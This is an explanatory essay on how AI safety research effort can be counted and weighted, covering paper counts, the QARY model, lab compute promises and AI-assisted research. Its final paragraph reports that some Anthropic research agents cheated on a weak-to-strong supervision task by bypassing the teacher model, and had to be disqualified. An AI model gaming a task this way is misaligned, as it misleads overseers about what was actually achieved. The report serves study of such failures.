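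Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues mention that publishing may help competitors build better models or help attackers get around protections. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that it was hard to get resources or permission to publish. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024 in the data of Strauss and colleagues, who think the company may have been publishing less on purpose. A fall in safety papers might likewise reflect a new publication policy rather than less research.

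Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished research by considering whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. This gives some idea of where unpublished research is likely, but it doesn't provide a way to count it.

Counts of papers miss work published in other forms. Strauss and colleagues leave out system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that companies publish when they release the model, so the safety reports that David Robinson oversaw at OpenAI would add nothing to the company's total. Silva and Oduro leave out preprints, workshop papers and industry reports. Out of 2,182 papers, they found only 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and two on controlling untrustworthy models. They see this as a sign that the field publishes little on the catastrophes it warns about. That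 is true of the conferences they studied, but companies often report such evaluations in system cards, so the research may be less rare overall than it is at those conferences.

Outsiders also lose credit. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, noted that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only in preprints, blog posts or blog comments. Six years later, a count of conference papers would still miss most volunteer work. From Apart Research, for example, it would include at most the fellows' 22 papers and leave out the hundreds of hackathon reports.

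Counting papers credits software unevenly. EleutherAI's test harness has been used in hundreds of papers, but it would count as one paper if its developers had written one about it, and otherwise as none. Someone who joined the project later and fixed a hundred bugs might not be an author of that paper.

Publication databases don't credit anyone for peer review. If each of the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 received four reviews and each review took five hours, reviewers spent almost 13 researcher-years on them, or about 51 if the conferences also rejected three safety papers for each one they accepted. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of these hours came from companies, universities or people working in their free time.

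### Authors without an institution

Volunteers who do write papers may be hard to find in a database. Leiden Madtrics' *Independent researchers* explains that three large publication databases, Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex, treat authors without an institution differently. OpenAlex has the most records with at least one such author. A count of independent researchers would therefore differ from one database to another.

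Some studies have no category for volunteers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI papers on arXiv into academic, industry, mixed and unknown. In 2025, 16,462 of the 44,832 papers, or 37 percent, were unknown. Most of these were probably not by volunteers. The two researchers inspected 50 and judged 62 percent to be academic, 30 percent mixed and the rest industry. They used these proportions to assign all the unknown papers to the other three groups.

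Sorting papers into academic, industry or mixed is reasonable for studying how companies and universities work together, but it leaves no category for a paper by three hobbyists, which ends up in one of the three anyway. When the text of a paper named no clear institution, Maganur and Kejriwal had a language model look at the authors' email domains and told it to treat commercial ones such as .com and .ai as industry. This could misclassify a volunteer with a personal website and a matching email address as a company researcher.

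Fractional counting doesn't credit institutions for the shares of unaffiliated coauthors. If a safety paper has two authors at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one volunteer, OpenAI gets 0.5 of the paper, Stanford gets 0.25 and the volunteer's 0.25 goes to neither. But Strauss and colleagues report totals only for their eleven institutions, so their results leave out the volunteer's share. Fractional counting reduced their 1,178 safety papers to 693. Most of the difference presumably belongs to coauthors elsewhere, who could be professors at other universities, engineers at small companies or volunteers.

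Larger teams reduce each author's share. Maganur and Kejriwal found that papers with only industry authors averaged 7.7 authors in 2025, compared with 4.8 for academic papers. For the same amount of work, a volunteer would get credit for about a fifth of a typical academic paper but an eighth of a typical industry one.

### Saying who did what

Contributor statements can correct some of this. Many journals ask authors to describe their parts in a paper using CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles that includes conceptualization, software, data curation, supervision and writing the original draft. People can have more than one role and can share roles. Authors can also say whether someone's part in a role was lead, equal or supporting.

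Here is how a statement might look for the paper by two OpenAI researchers, a Stanford professor and a volunteer:

| Author | Roles | Share if all authors are equal | Share if all roles are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher 1 | Conceptualization, original draft | 25% | 22% |
| OpenAI researcher 2 | Resources | 25% | 11% |
| Stanford professor | Supervision, editing | 25% | 22% |
| Volunteer | Software, data curation, investigation, validation | 25% | 44% |

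The statement shows, unlike the author list, that the volunteer built the software and ran the experiments. If every role counts equally, the volunteer's share rises to 44 percent and OpenAI's falls from 50 to 33 percent.

These new percentages may not be fairer. "Resources" might mean that the second OpenAI researcher forwarded an email, or that she secured computing time that the experiment depended on. CRediT records what people did, but not how long it took or how much it mattered. Co-authors write the statement themselves, and a junior author may hesitate to dispute the credit a famous supervisor claims.

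Many machine learning papers have no such statement, so nobody could use CRediT to recount the papers in these studies. CRediT also covers only the people the authors choose to name, which leaves out reviewers and most people who maintain the software a paper relies on. It doesn't record whether contributors were paid, so a researcher would still have to ask them whether they were volunteers or staff.

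## Weighting research time by skill and relevance

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned a model to compare programs that draw people into safety research, such as student groups, prizes and conference events. The model uses one unit for all of them, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is a researcher-year multiplied by weights for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic.

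### How the weights work

Each weight is an exchange rate between hours of research. If a funder would trade two hours of an engineer's research for one hour of otherwise similar research by a scientist, the engineer's hour has a weight of 0.5. Similarly, an hour by someone with an ability of 2 is worth two hours by an average researcher, and an hour on a topic with a relevance of 10 is worth ten hours on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them), which the modelers chose as the reference topic.

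| Weight | What counts as 1 | Other values in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | A research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | The average machine learning researcher | 0.9 to 1.5 for students, 10 for an unusually productive scientist |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 100 for keeping AI from seeking power, 10 for trojans, 0 for topics with little bearing on safety |

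Trojans are hidden behaviors that somebody plants in an AI model and sets off with a secret trigger.

The formula for a single piece of work is

QARYs = (hours ÷ 2,000) × type × ability × relevance × 0.8^(years of delay).

The last term discounts research by 20 percent for each year it is delayed. A researcher-year that starts in two years counts as 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and one that starts in eight years counts as 0.17, so it takes about six of those to equal one today. A career that never ended would count as only five years of present work, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5.

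The modelers discount later research because new research topics often grow exponentially at first. A topic that starts a year earlier might have 20 percent more researchers at any later date. They thought 30 percent was plausible too, especially if dangerous AI is close. Others might argue that the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models and better concepts. Someone who thought research gained 20 percent in value each year would count a researcher-year eight years from now as 4.3 researcher-years today, about 25 times the modelers' figure.

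The discount also means that QARYs calculated at different dates can't simply be added together. A researcher-year in 2026 is worth 0.51 when calculated from 2023, but 1 when calculated from 2026.

The full model follows people over 60 years and adds terms for their productivity relative to its peak and for their chance of staying in AI. The chance of staying can matter a lot. Based on figures in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), 56 percent of the people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025. That overstates how many left research, since some will have published elsewhere or will post again later.

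### Volunteers and lab scientists compared

Suppose 100 volunteers each give 200 hours in a year to an open safety project, while four scientists work full time on research at an AI lab. The volunteers supply 20,000 hours, or ten researcher-years, and the scientists supply four. Most of the volunteers are engineers and students with little research experience, so an evaluator gives them a type weight of 0.5 and an ability of 0.6, and gives their topic a relevance of 1. The scientists have a type weight of 1 and an ability of 1.2, but half of their research only makes a product more appealing, so its relevance is 0.5.

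Volunteers: 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 3 QARYs

Scientists: 4 × 1 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 2.4 QARYs

The volunteers have the higher total. But if a second evaluator thinks the product research is just as useful for safety, the scientists' relevance rises to 1 and their total to 4.8, which reverses the order even though the hours worked are the same. The two groups tie when the scientists' relevance is 0.625, so ranking them correctly would require knowing whether the true figure is above or below that.

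The other weights can also change which group contributes more. The Center for AI Safety's model gives engineers and PhD students a type weight of 0.1, which would reduce the volunteers' total to 0.6 QARYs, a quarter of the scientists' lower total. If the volunteers started at once and scientists with a relevance of 1 began three years later, the scientists would supply 4.8 × 0.51 = 2.5 QARYs, fewer than the volunteers' 3.

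Because the formula multiplies the weights, it also multiplies their errors. If each of the three weights could be half or double its true value, the volunteers' 3 QARYs could be anywhere from 0.4 to 24, and the scientists' 2.4 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 19.

Fixed weights also assume that one kind of work can replace another. In the model, 100 hours of an engineer's research equal one hour of a professor's, but ten professors with nobody to run their experiments would value an engineer's time far more than that. The weights can only hold for small changes to a particular mix of people, and volunteer projects and labs have very different mixes.

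### What the model found

The modelers estimated how many QARYs people would produce with and without each program, and took the difference as the program's benefit. For comparison, they included two hypothetical grants that pay a scientist or a PhD student to study trojans.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days of training and a scholarship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
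| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Grant to a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Grant to a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
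| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

According to these estimates, a dollar spent on the social event did about 6,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on the Atlas Fellowship. Part of the gap is easy to believe, since the event cost about $15 per person and the fellowship was expensive. But 150 QARYs is a lot for a social event, especially since the modelers counted anyone they thought had stayed for more than five minutes.

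A reader who went through the code found that the event had about 312 attendees on average in the model, or roughly half a QARY each, and thought this surprisingly high. Three inputs produce most of it. The model raises the average relevance of an attendee's later research by about 0.05, from 0.206 to 0.257. It counts the average attendee as about 2.2 scientists, because some are professors and each professor counts as ten. And it spreads the change over a career, which is worth up to five years after discounting:

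0.05 × 2.2 × 5 = 0.55 QARYs.

If the event had changed people's research by a tenth as much, it would have scored 2,900 QARYs per $1 million and fallen behind the workshop. Nobody could notice a difference that small in one person's work. The modelers got such numbers by asking people who ran programs what they believed about participants' research, then adjusting the answers for consistency. They said this method was not robust enough for such an important number, and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of similar people who hadn't taken part.

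The modelers acknowledged other weaknesses. Most assumptions in the student models were second-hand guesses made after brief thought, and the modelers adjusted some to fit the center's views. They hadn't discussed the Atlas figures with that program's main organizers. They warned that a social event can't grow the way a prize or workshop can, so spending $1 million on parties would not produce 29,000 QARYs. They calculated that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a program's benefit by a factor of a thousand.

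The model gives policy work no value. A lobbyist who persuades a government to require safety tests and the official who drafts the rule both produce zero QARYs. Of the 1,100 full-time equivalents in McAleese's count of the field, the 500 in non-technical work would score zero, as would PauseAI's volunteers. The modelers considered this narrow focus on research the model's most important limitation. They suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but that would require deciding how many hours of research a new law is worth.

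### The hidden tens

Several readers couldn't see how one scientist could produce 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) in a single year. The modelers gave this scientist an ability of 10 and research on trojans a relevance of 10, which multiply to 100 QARYs. Small reductions for delay and productivity bring the total down to 84. One reader then searched the published code for the ability figure, found it set to 1 in every parameter file, and asked where the 10 came from.

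The grant's ranking depends on the ability assigned to the scientist who receives it. The modelers gave everyone at the workshop, the social event and the prize an ability of 1. If the scientist also had average ability, the grant would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, slightly fewer than the summer course. With an ability of 10, it produces nine times as many per dollar as the course. A funder who looked only at the results could conclude that paying scientists is far better than teaching undergraduates, but most of the difference comes from assuming that the funder can pick exceptional scientists.

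The modelers thought differences in ability could be enormous when judged in hindsight from publication records, but were less confident that anyone could spot them in advance. This is a good reason to give a promising student a weight close to 1. It applies less strongly to grants for scientists, who already have a record.

A defender of the model justified its weights for different types of researcher partly by citation counts. The average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD, so a weight ten times as high seemed reasonable. But citations also reflect seniority and reputation. If a professor's citations come from papers that students mostly wrote, giving the professor a weight of 10 and then adding the students' own hours also counts some of the work twice.

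### How unequal researchers are

Research output is very unequal, which gives some support to large ability weights. Kyvik (1989), in *Productivity differences fields of learning, and Lotka's law*, found that about 20 percent of tenured staff at Norwegian universities produced half of all publications, and the more productive half of staff produced almost 85 percent. The pattern was much the same in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities, and adjusting for publication type and number of authors made no essential difference.

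Research output is at least as unequal in newer data. In Norway, the most productive 10 percent of researchers earned 43 percent of publication points in 2020, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. These points use fractional counting and give more credit for prestigious outlets. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reports that the top 10 percent of Polish scientists have produced about half of the country's research over three decades, and the top 1 percent about a tenth.

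A Polish scientist in the top 1 percent therefore publishes about ten times as much as the average one. This is similar to the 10 that the modelers gave their imaginary scientist for ability, but output also depends on several other things, some of which the QARY formula already includes.

Estimating ability from output can count hours twice. In earlier surveys, Kwiek found that top performers work longer and spend more of their time on research. If someone publishes twice as much because they work twice as many hours, the first term of the formula already doubles their credit, and an ability of 2 would double it again. Seniority causes the same problem. PRIO reports that men's higher output in Norway mostly disappears when they are compared with women of the same rank in the same field. An evaluator who gave professors a high type weight and then set their ability by their long publication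 lists would be rewarding rank twice.

Help from other people also raises output. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of 778 academics in matched pairs. One member of each pair moved to a place with more funded students and postdocs, and the other to a place with fewer. The researchers concluded that elite universities publish more because they have more of these junior researchers, not because of differences in talent. A volunteer working alone has no such help, so a short publication list is weak evidence about their ability.

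By contrast, *The European research elite* (2025) found that individual rather than institutional characteristics predicted who was in the most productive group of researchers across 11 countries. It presents this as possible support for the idea that some researchers have more inner drive. Both findings could be true, because extra staff may explain why one university publishes more than another without explaining why two people in the same department differ.

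Early success can also bring recognition and money, which make later success easier. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. After 20 years, two researchers who started with similar ability could have very different records. Kwiek and Roszka note that this can't explain differences among the youngest scientists, who have had no time to accumulate an advantage, so some of the inequality probably comes from ability or motivation.

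Past output is also an unreliable guide to future output. Li and colleagues followed computer scientists who were in the top 5 percent by first-author papers in 2018–2020. Between 2021 and 2025, the average output of those still publishing rose by about a third because a few people published much more, but the median stayed at two papers a year. With a different way of counting papers, 43 percent of those still publishing published less in 2025 than in 2021. An evaluator who gave the whole group the same high ability weight in 2020 would have been wrong about many of them five years later.

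AI writing tools may be adding to the problem. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who started using language models to write posted between 36 and 60 percent more papers, depending on the website. The tools may not have caused the whole increase, because the researchers dated each person's adoption by the first paper that seemed AI-assisted, and people are more likely to produce such a paper when they are writing a lot. Even so, an evaluator who inferred ability from the number of papers would have given some people a higher weight because they used a chatbot.

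Counting papers can also understate how much more the best researchers contribute than others, because it treats all papers as equal. Kwiek and Roszka found that top performers stood out mainly in the most prestigious journals and hardly at all in ordinary ones, though journal prestige is an imperfect sign of quality.

Researchers seem to differ several-fold in what they produce per year. An ability weight should reflect how much they would differ with the same hours, rank and help, which the evidence doesn't show. The evidence also comes from university staff, most of whom do not work on AI safety, so we can infer little from it about volunteers. If volunteers were as unequal as Kyvik's professors, 20 of the 100 in the invented project would supply half of its 3 QARYs, and hardly any of the volunteers would have a weight close to the average of 0.6.

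### How much of academia counts?

People disagreed about how to weight relevance before the QARY model existed. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that people who called AI safety neglected had overlooked thousands of academics. These academics worked on related problems, such as making AI more reliable or easier to understand, though they weren't trying to control future superhuman systems.

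Leech compared them with dedicated safety researchers, mostly at organizations connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He cited partial counts of this group. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on a forum for alignment research, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on alignment full time. An annual review of the field covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. Academia had an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists working on AI.

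To estimate how much of that work mattered for safety, Leech used the formula

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present systems safer. CS is the fraction of capability work that also makes present systems safer. SL is the fraction of present safety work that also helps control much more advanced AI. Leech put his guesses for these values into a spreadsheet and told readers to replace them with their own.

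Here is how the formula works with invented percentages. If 80 percent of the work is on capabilities, 5 percent is on present safety, 5 percent of the capability work overlaps with present safety, and 10 percent of present safety carries over to advanced AI, then

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.009.

For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 810 people. Leech then assumed that their work was 80 percent less effective than dedicated research, which leaves the equivalent of 162 dedicated researchers, more than the 110 in the annual review.

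Leech thought his estimate was conservative because he had left out industry, other academic fields and the best-known academic safety centers. He also left out some advantages of academia, including its many senior researchers and their influence on students and policy. As a check, he listed nine useful ideas that had come from academics, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behavior.

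Buck Shlegeris, a dedicated safety researcher, replied that there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right. He estimated that dedicated researchers had done about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value, which would require a discount much larger than 80 percent. He thought alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He also doubted that senior academics could help safety students much, because most advisers he knew of didn't have very good ideas about long-term alignment.

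Shlegeris also noticed a problem with Leech's list of examples. It had nine academic contributions from about two decades, but Leech said that two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 alone seemed more significant. Leech replied that he had come across the nine by chance and hadn't searched systematically. The list therefore shows that academics have made some contributions to safety, but not how many.

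Both men accepted that academia was much larger and that some of its work helped. Their estimates differ mainly in how much an hour of that work is worth. With the invented figures of 810 academics and 110 dedicated researchers, the discount alone decides who contributed more:

| Discount on academic work | Equivalent dedicated researchers | Academia's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 729 | 87% |
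| 80%, as Leech assumed | 162 | 60% |
| 94%, which roughly fits Shlegeris's estimate | 49 | 31% |
| 98% | 16 | 13% |

The figures of 10 and 98 percent come from another reader, who was unsure how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of catastrophic risk from AI. This reader wouldn't have been very surprised by either figure.

The discount and SL are both relevance weights. Because SL appears in both parts of Leech's formula, halving it halves academia's estimated contribution, whatever the other percentages are. Leech acknowledged that the contribution would be close to zero if work on present systems had almost no bearing on advanced ones.

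Nobody in the discussion had measured relevance. Shlegeris's 70 percent estimate was an overall impression, and he belonged to the group it favored. Leech disclosed being a PhD student, which gave him a stake on the other side. Leech asked whether anyone knew of a review that weighed past contributions to alignment by value. He later thought the post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound, and said the model could be extremely useful if someone replaced headcount with any proxy for progress on the real problem.

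A single relevance weight may also be too simple. Another reader suggested separating work that improves AI research in general, such as better tools and theory, from work on alignment itself. General work can help a lot at first, but as a field grows and branches out, less of the new work is relevant to any particular problem. So academia could deserve much of the credit for past progress even if one more academic today would add little.

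### Asking experts about relevance

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security, 105 in all, and 53 did so. The experts gave an area two ratings from 1 to 5: how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and how far they agreed that spending $10 million on it over two years would bring clear progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a score for the area's promise, with a maximum of 25.

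Adversarial robustness, the QARY model's reference topic, scored 9.75 and ranked 65th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. The top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, scored 21.25. This suggests that many safety topics deserve a relevance above 1, but each rating behind these two scores came from at most four people. People were also asked to rate areas they knew well, so they may have favored their own fields.

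Experts disagreed strongly even about areas with more raters. Twelve people rated research on building AI systems whose safety can be verified, and their ratings varied more than those for any other area. The average importance was 3.92, close to "agree", but some of the experts must have disagreed strongly to produce that spread. Ratings varied less for monitoring AI agents and for methods for evaluating models.

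The scores can't serve directly as relevance weights, because agreeing strongly with a statement doesn't mean that an hour on that topic is worth five times as much as an hour on a topic rated 1. The scale also limits how far apart two topics' scores can be. Defending against poisoned training data and backdoors, the survey's closest match to the work on trojans, scored 14.06, which is 1.4 times the score for adversarial robustness. In the Center for AI Safety's model, trojans had ten times the weight of adversarial robustness. If the four lab scientists in the invented comparison spent all their time on trojans, they would contribute 48 QARYs using the center's weight and 6.9 using the survey's ratio, compared with 3 from the volunteers.

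## Access, computing power and AI assistance

Two researchers with the same QARY weights can get very different amounts done in an hour, because the weights cover their skill and topic but not their resources. One may have hundreds of chips, an unreleased model and several AI agents, while the other has a laptop and a free chatbot.

### What lab staff can use

AI companies usually release only the finished version of a model, and often let people use it only over the internet, which hides its internal computations. This limits what outsiders can study. Most of the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used small open models that anyone can download. But even the most skilled volunteer couldn't have run one of the experiments, because it needed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from before most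 of its alignment training.

Companies also have records of how people use their products. In research on how AI affects programmers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) relied on one company's private logs. A safety researcher would need similar access to measure how often people try to misuse a chatbot.

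Colleagues help by sharing what they have already tried. Chen and colleagues had five AI agents work on the same safety problem. The agents closed 23 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score when they could read each other's results, and 17 percent when they couldn't. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the difference may be partly luck.

Working at a lab doesn't guarantee computing power. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research.

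### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to that amount. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

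The promise was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had "secured", the promise meant

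| Reading of the promise | Chips for the team | Chips per person, for a team of 25 | Share of OpenAI's 2025 computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each year | 20,600 | 824 | 1.2% |
| 5 percent in each year | 5,150 | 206 | 0.3% |

OpenAI may have secured more than this by ordering chips it hadn't yet received. Even so, if a company growing this fast promises a share of the computing power it has today, that amount soon becomes a small part of its total. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team around 1 percent of its 2025 computing power.

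The amount would still have been enormous by the standards of outside research. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, running 824 chips for a year costs about $14 million, while Apart Research spends about $5,000 per fellow.

### What labs disclose now

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capabilities equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

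The 6 percent can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured, including what it used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split about evenly between research and customers. If Anthropic's was split the same way, 6 percent of its research computing power would be about 3 percent of its total. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) discusses a different 20 percent, which is the extra computing power OpenAI says it needs to run its new monitoring, not a research budget.

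One week is also a small sample, since a single large training run could change the share. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job and publish totals for each type of work. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, such as by mislabeling jobs, but that extra audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean percentage points, the error could be as large as Anthropic's safety share.

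Even an accurate share wouldn't show what a company gave up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra safety computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. Two companies could therefore report the same increase in safety computing power and have quite different effects on risk.

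### What outsiders get

Outside researchers can get some of these resources through fellowships, credits and special access. A fellowship may provide pay, mentors and computing power, but not necessarily access to the lab's own models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says in a footnote that all projects in the company's fellows program use open-weight models. The later study by Chen and colleagues, whose first author was a fellow, did use an unreleased Claude model, but another author worked at Anthropic.

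Credits pay for using a lab's released models over the internet. They are enough for many tests of how a model behaves, but they don't let the researcher see the model's activations or retrain it freely.

The broadest access goes to a few evaluators, and hobbyists are unlikely to get it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to "ongoing, employee-like access" for independent evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access to data and systems comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report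 incidents, which is different from having the freedom and computing power to pursue their own research.

Anyone measuring outsiders' work should record what access the outsiders had. A small number of findings from people who could only type questions into a chatbot is weak evidence of what they would have found with the model's weights.

### Four times the people, twice the work

Adding people to a research field usually increases its output by less than the increase in headcount, because some of them duplicate each other's work and the best ideas may already be taken. Economists often describe this with the formula

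effective labor = N^λ,

where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is an exponent between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, four times as many people do 4^0.5 = 2 times as much work. If λ is 1, there are no diminishing returns. One more person adds about λ times the average contribution, so with an exponent of 0.5, the newest member of a large field adds half as much as the average member.

The exponent is hard to estimate because, as a field grows, its tools usually improve and its easy problems run out, which also affects output. An estimate from another science might not apply to AI safety. The choice of exponent makes a large difference to the result. By McAleese's count, the number of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, which would mean 19 percent more work with an exponent of 0.25, 41 percent more with 0.5 and 68 percent more with 0.75.

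Volunteers on separate projects don't wait for each other or attend the same meetings, which is a reason to give them a higher exponent. The formula also depends on how people are grouped. With λ = 0.5, and taking one person working alone as the unit, 100 volunteers would supply

- 10 units on a single project
- 32 units on ten projects of ten people
- 100 units on 100 projects of one person.

But labs have separate teams too. OpenAI's roughly 200 safety workers would supply 14 units if counted as one group and 32 if counted as five teams of 40. Counting the volunteers separately but the lab as one group would favor the volunteers for no good reason.

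Separate projects can also duplicate each other more because nobody coordinates them. Anthropic had nine AI agents work on the same research problem. They scored 0.97 out of 1 when each was given a different, vague starting point. Without different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and scored less than 0.7. A hundred volunteers who all pick a topic from the same introductory course may also settle on similar ideas. The exponent should depend on how much people's work overlaps, and whether they are paid is only a rough guide to that.

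A hundred volunteers who each give two hours a week work as many hours in total as five full-time employees, but they need more coordination. Entering 5 in the formula leaves out that extra coordination, while entering 100 doesn't account for how few hours each volunteer works.

### When AI writes the code

AI assistance increases how much people produce, and raises some counts of output much more than others. He et al. studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

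AI probably caused only part of the increase. The study's cautious estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise.

The extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Since the total more than tripled, the number that no human reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold. A count of merged changes would not measure the added work for reviewers or the decline in human review.

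Humans review an even smaller share of the changes made by people who run many AI agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that this share was less than 30 percent, compared with about 80 percent for changes made without AI. Some of this gap predates the agents, because humans reviewed only about 50 percent of the same people's changes in early 2024.

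Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that the effect of AI shrank at each step toward finished software. With all three generations of AI tools, the number of commits rose by 180 percent, projects worked on by 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but their total use did not increase.

The researchers explain this with bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, put the pieces together and decide that the program is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one step, where code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

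output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3).

C and H both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI raises C by 180 percent, to 2.8, and people work no more than before, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output could not exceed 1.26.

For an open safety project, this means commits from 2022 and 2026 can't be compared directly. A volunteer whose commits nearly tripled may have released only slightly more, and a contributor who refuses to use AI may look lazy beside one who uses it. The number of releases, or of organizations that run a test, is a more reliable measure.

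Staff counts have a similar problem. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Counting an agent-workday as a person's workday would make 200 safety workers count as 820 if they used agents at that rate. But an agent can spend a day repeating a failed experiment, so the two kinds of workday aren't equivalent.

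### AI systems that do alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that agents based on its model Claude had outperformed two of its researchers on one alignment problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for humans supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. The two researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

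The agents scored higher than the humans but were not clearly more efficient. If the humans worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues say they pay human researchers, those 112 hours would cost $16,800, not counting the chips the humans used.

The best method carried over well to math problems (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it had released to customers, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and instructed the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher model. The researchers had to find and disqualify such entries.

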